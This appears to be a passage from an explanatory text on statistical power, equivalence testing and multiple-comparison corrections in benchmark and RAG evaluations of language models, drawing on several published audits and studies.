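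You can also judge a planned test by its expected number of discordant questions. According to *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models' fairness, nine discordant pairs give 80% power only if at least 91% of them favour the same side. With a three-to-one split, the same power takes about 30 discordant pairs. After these calculations, the project raised one of its tests from 30 to 50 pairs of prompts and decided to report groups of 30 to 40 pairs with intervals but no significance test.

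Sampling several answers per question can also help. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect gaps as small as 13.2 points with 80% power if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. But experts would need about 820 hours to mark the extra answers, whereas they could achieve the same precision in about 570 hours by writing about 410 more questions and marking the answers to them.

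### Underpowered comparisons in published research

Card and colleagues examined GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests. For each one they estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that a comparison would detect with 80% power, and set it beside the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record. On the three smallest tests, the claimed improvements were well below what the test could reliably detect:

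| Test | Examples | Detectable gap | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |

The larger tests had enough power to detect typical gains. Most of the papers had published no significance test, so Card and colleagues used other comparisons to predict the power and significance of each claim. They predicted that only 46% of the claims would have had adequate power and about 51% would have been significant.

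Comparisons based on human ratings used even fewer items. Card and colleagues collected 117 such comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. Their simulations suggested that the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, unless the ratings varied unusually little.

This evidence is six years old, but the problem persists in neighbouring fields. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) audited methods that choose which frames of a long video to give a model before it answers a question, a task similar to retrieval. With 200 questions, the detectable gaps were 8.3 to 10.4 points, while the gains reported in that literature are 1 to 5 points. With 900 questions, the detectable gaps were still above 4 points. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical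 benchmarks, publishes a detectable gap for each benchmark, averaged over pairs of models, such as 0.8 points for one and 8.7 for another. It presents these values as support for the significance of its results, but they describe only how sensitive each benchmark is, so each difference between models still has to be tested for significance.

Two recent audits examined how RAG papers report their evaluations. For *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026), two annotators checked whether 55 papers on RAG and other multi-step systems reported what a reader would need to repeat the evaluation. Only 12% of the RAG papers reported controls on randomness, such as the random seed or the number of runs. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the evaluations in 20 papers of all kinds from the text alone, and succeeded for two. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph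 Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 health care studies. People evaluated the answers in 94 of them, but only 26 of those 94 reported how much the evaluators agreed.

Neither audit was designed to record significance tests or sample sizes, so the share of RAG comparisons that are underpowered is unknown, though it is probably high among those that use small expert-written sets. If two systems disagree on 26% of questions, even a 300-question test can reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more. All the gaps between the retrieval systems in the AI policy test were smaller than that.

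### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equal"

A test can show no significant difference because the two systems are equally good or because it had too few questions. The result for A and B isn't significant, but the interval includes a 24-point lead for A. Anyone who concluded that the systems were equally good, and bought B because it was cheaper, might be getting a much worse system.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare six models with and without retrieval. Retrieval significantly improved four of them. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 6.4 points, with an interval from 4.5 to 8.2. The change for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significant, and the paper calls it negligible. Claude's narrow interval suggests that the study was precise enough to show this, but the evidence has to come from Gemini's interval, not its *p*-value.

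An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two systems differ by more than a set margin, and looks for evidence against it. The researchers first choose the margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that A is better by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is worse by more than the margin. If they can rule out both at the 5% level, they call the systems equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) uses this test with a margin of 2 points in either direction.

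The 90% interval for the difference between A and B runs from −2 to 22 points. It extends beyond the 5-point margin, so the equivalence test fails, and the 50 questions have shown neither a difference nor equivalence. They could hardly have shown equivalence, because even if A and B had tied, with 26% of the questions discordant, the interval would have extended 12 points in each direction. For an 80% chance of showing that two equally good systems are within 5 points of each other, the experts would need about 890 questions. For a margin of 10 points, they would need about 220. A firm that only wants to know whether the cheaper B is much worse can run just one of the two tests, but that test would also fail here with a 5-point margin, since B could still be 22 points worse.

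*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) reports both a clear difference and a near tie. On questions that people had selected, a system that searches a graph of company records beat ordinary embedding search by 68.5 points on correctness, with an interval from 56.5 to 79.7. A gap that large can be detected without hundreds of questions. On a set of automatically generated questions, the two systems differed by only 0.7 points on faithfulness to the sources, with *p* = 0.69 and an interval from −4.4 to 2.9. That whole interval is within 5 points of zero, so a researcher who had fixed this margin in advance could call the systems equivalent on this measure. The intervals don't include variation in the judge's marking, because the judge marked each answer only once.

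The margin has to be fixed in advance because anyone who has seen an interval can choose a margin just wide enough to contain it. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how much a prompt's wording affects LLM judges, discloses that it decided effects below 0.02 were not meaningful only after the first judge's results were known. An earlier version with three judges had reported no effect on judgments of factuality. In the new version, with 24 judges, only four of the estimates for factuality were below the threshold.

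*Beyond Top-K* uses 51 questions, too few for an equivalence test. It sensibly reports the smallest detectable gap beside every comparison and doesn't treat a null result as evidence that the two systems perform equally well.

### The best of 20 variants

Developers usually compare more than two systems. They try different passage lengths, prompts and models, test each variant on the same questions and keep the best. Suppose 20 variants all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On 50 questions their scores will vary by chance, and the best score can be expected to be 90%. With five variants it would be 86%, and with 100 variants 93%. On new questions the winner's expected score would be 80%, because its lead was due to chance.

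By the same calculation, A's lead over B could come from choosing the best of many variants. If A were the best of 20 variants that each had B's true accuracy of 70%, its expected score would be about 82%, slightly more than it actually scored. Real variants share many errors, which reduces the effect, but if their scores were as closely correlated as those of A and B, the expected best score would still be nearly 80%. Readers therefore need to know how many variants the developers tried on these questions before choosing A.

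*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested 450 configurations of RAG systems. Based on their separate gains, the three changes that helped retrieval most were expected to improve it by 47% together, but a system with all three improved by only 17%. The paper attributes the shortfall to interactions between the changes, and a follow-up test planned in advance supported this (*p* = 0.007). Selection may also have contributed, because the three largest of many measured gains were probably overestimates.

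### Remedies and what they cost

The most reliable remedy is for developers to tune on some of the questions and test their final choice once on the rest. However, splitting a set of 50 in half raises the smallest gap that the final test can reliably detect from about 19 to 25 points. It is better to tune on generated questions, which work fairly well for settings such as the number of passages, and save all the expert questions for the final test.

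Developers who have tested many variants on the same questions can correct for the number of tests. If 20 independent comparisons between equally good systems each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a *p* of 0.0025 or less. On 13 discordant questions, a variant would have to win all 13, since even 12–1 gives *p* = 0.0034. Keeping 80% power to detect a 10-point gap would require about 370 questions instead of 200.

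Holm's method is slightly less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold only to the smallest *p*-value, divides the 5% by one fewer test for each *p*-value after that, and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. Chandrahas used it on the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. Those three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points. The test was unpaired because the results for individual questions weren't public, and a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

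A milder correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), a study of code generation, this correction raised the *p*-values for gains of nearly 6 points from retrieval from about 0.015 to 0.057. The power was only 0.55 to 0.73, so the gains may well be real. No correction lowers the winner's inflated score, so new questions are needed to measure how good the winner really is.

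Developers can avoid most of this cost by deciding before the test which comparison matters. One planned comparison needs no correction, and the others can be reported as exploratory. Chacón Sartori and García (2026), in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, registered four comparisons of a new method for choosing passages with two existing ones, called greedy and MMR. An LLM judge chose the better answer to each of 200 questions in computer science and 200 in materials science. The questions in each field came in ten groups of 20 on related topics. The table gives *p*-values from two methods that allow for the groups:

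| Existing method | Field | Answers won by the new method | *p*, simple resampling of groups | *p*, method for few groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | computer science | 57.4% | 0.025 | 0.052 |
| Greedy | materials science | 58.9% | 0.021 | 0.039 |
| MMR | computer science | 60.1% | below 0.001 | 0.004 |
| MMR | materials science | 61.7% | 0.003 | 0.020 |

Chacón Sartori and García report that all four differences look significant in a test that ignores the groups, but only one does in their analysis. Allowing for the groups with the last method removes one result, and the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 removes two more. The registered plan seems to describe the simpler resampling, by which two results would pass, so a plan has to name the precise method. With only ten groups, the last column is more trustworthy, and an exact test gave similar values. Chacón Sartori and García also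 kept a public log of their departures from the plan, such as using a newer judge.

Planning also has to cover what happens after an inconclusive result. If the experts on the invented archive see *p* = 0.27, write 150 more questions and test all 200 together, they have two chances of a false alarm, and the overall risk rises from 5% to about 9%. They can prevent this by setting the threshold at 0.025 for each test, or by deciding before the first test that the 50 questions are only a pilot and basing their conclusion on 150 new questions alone, whatever the pilot shows. The second option doesn't use the first 50 questions as evidence, so it also works if the developers have tuned A on them in the meantime.
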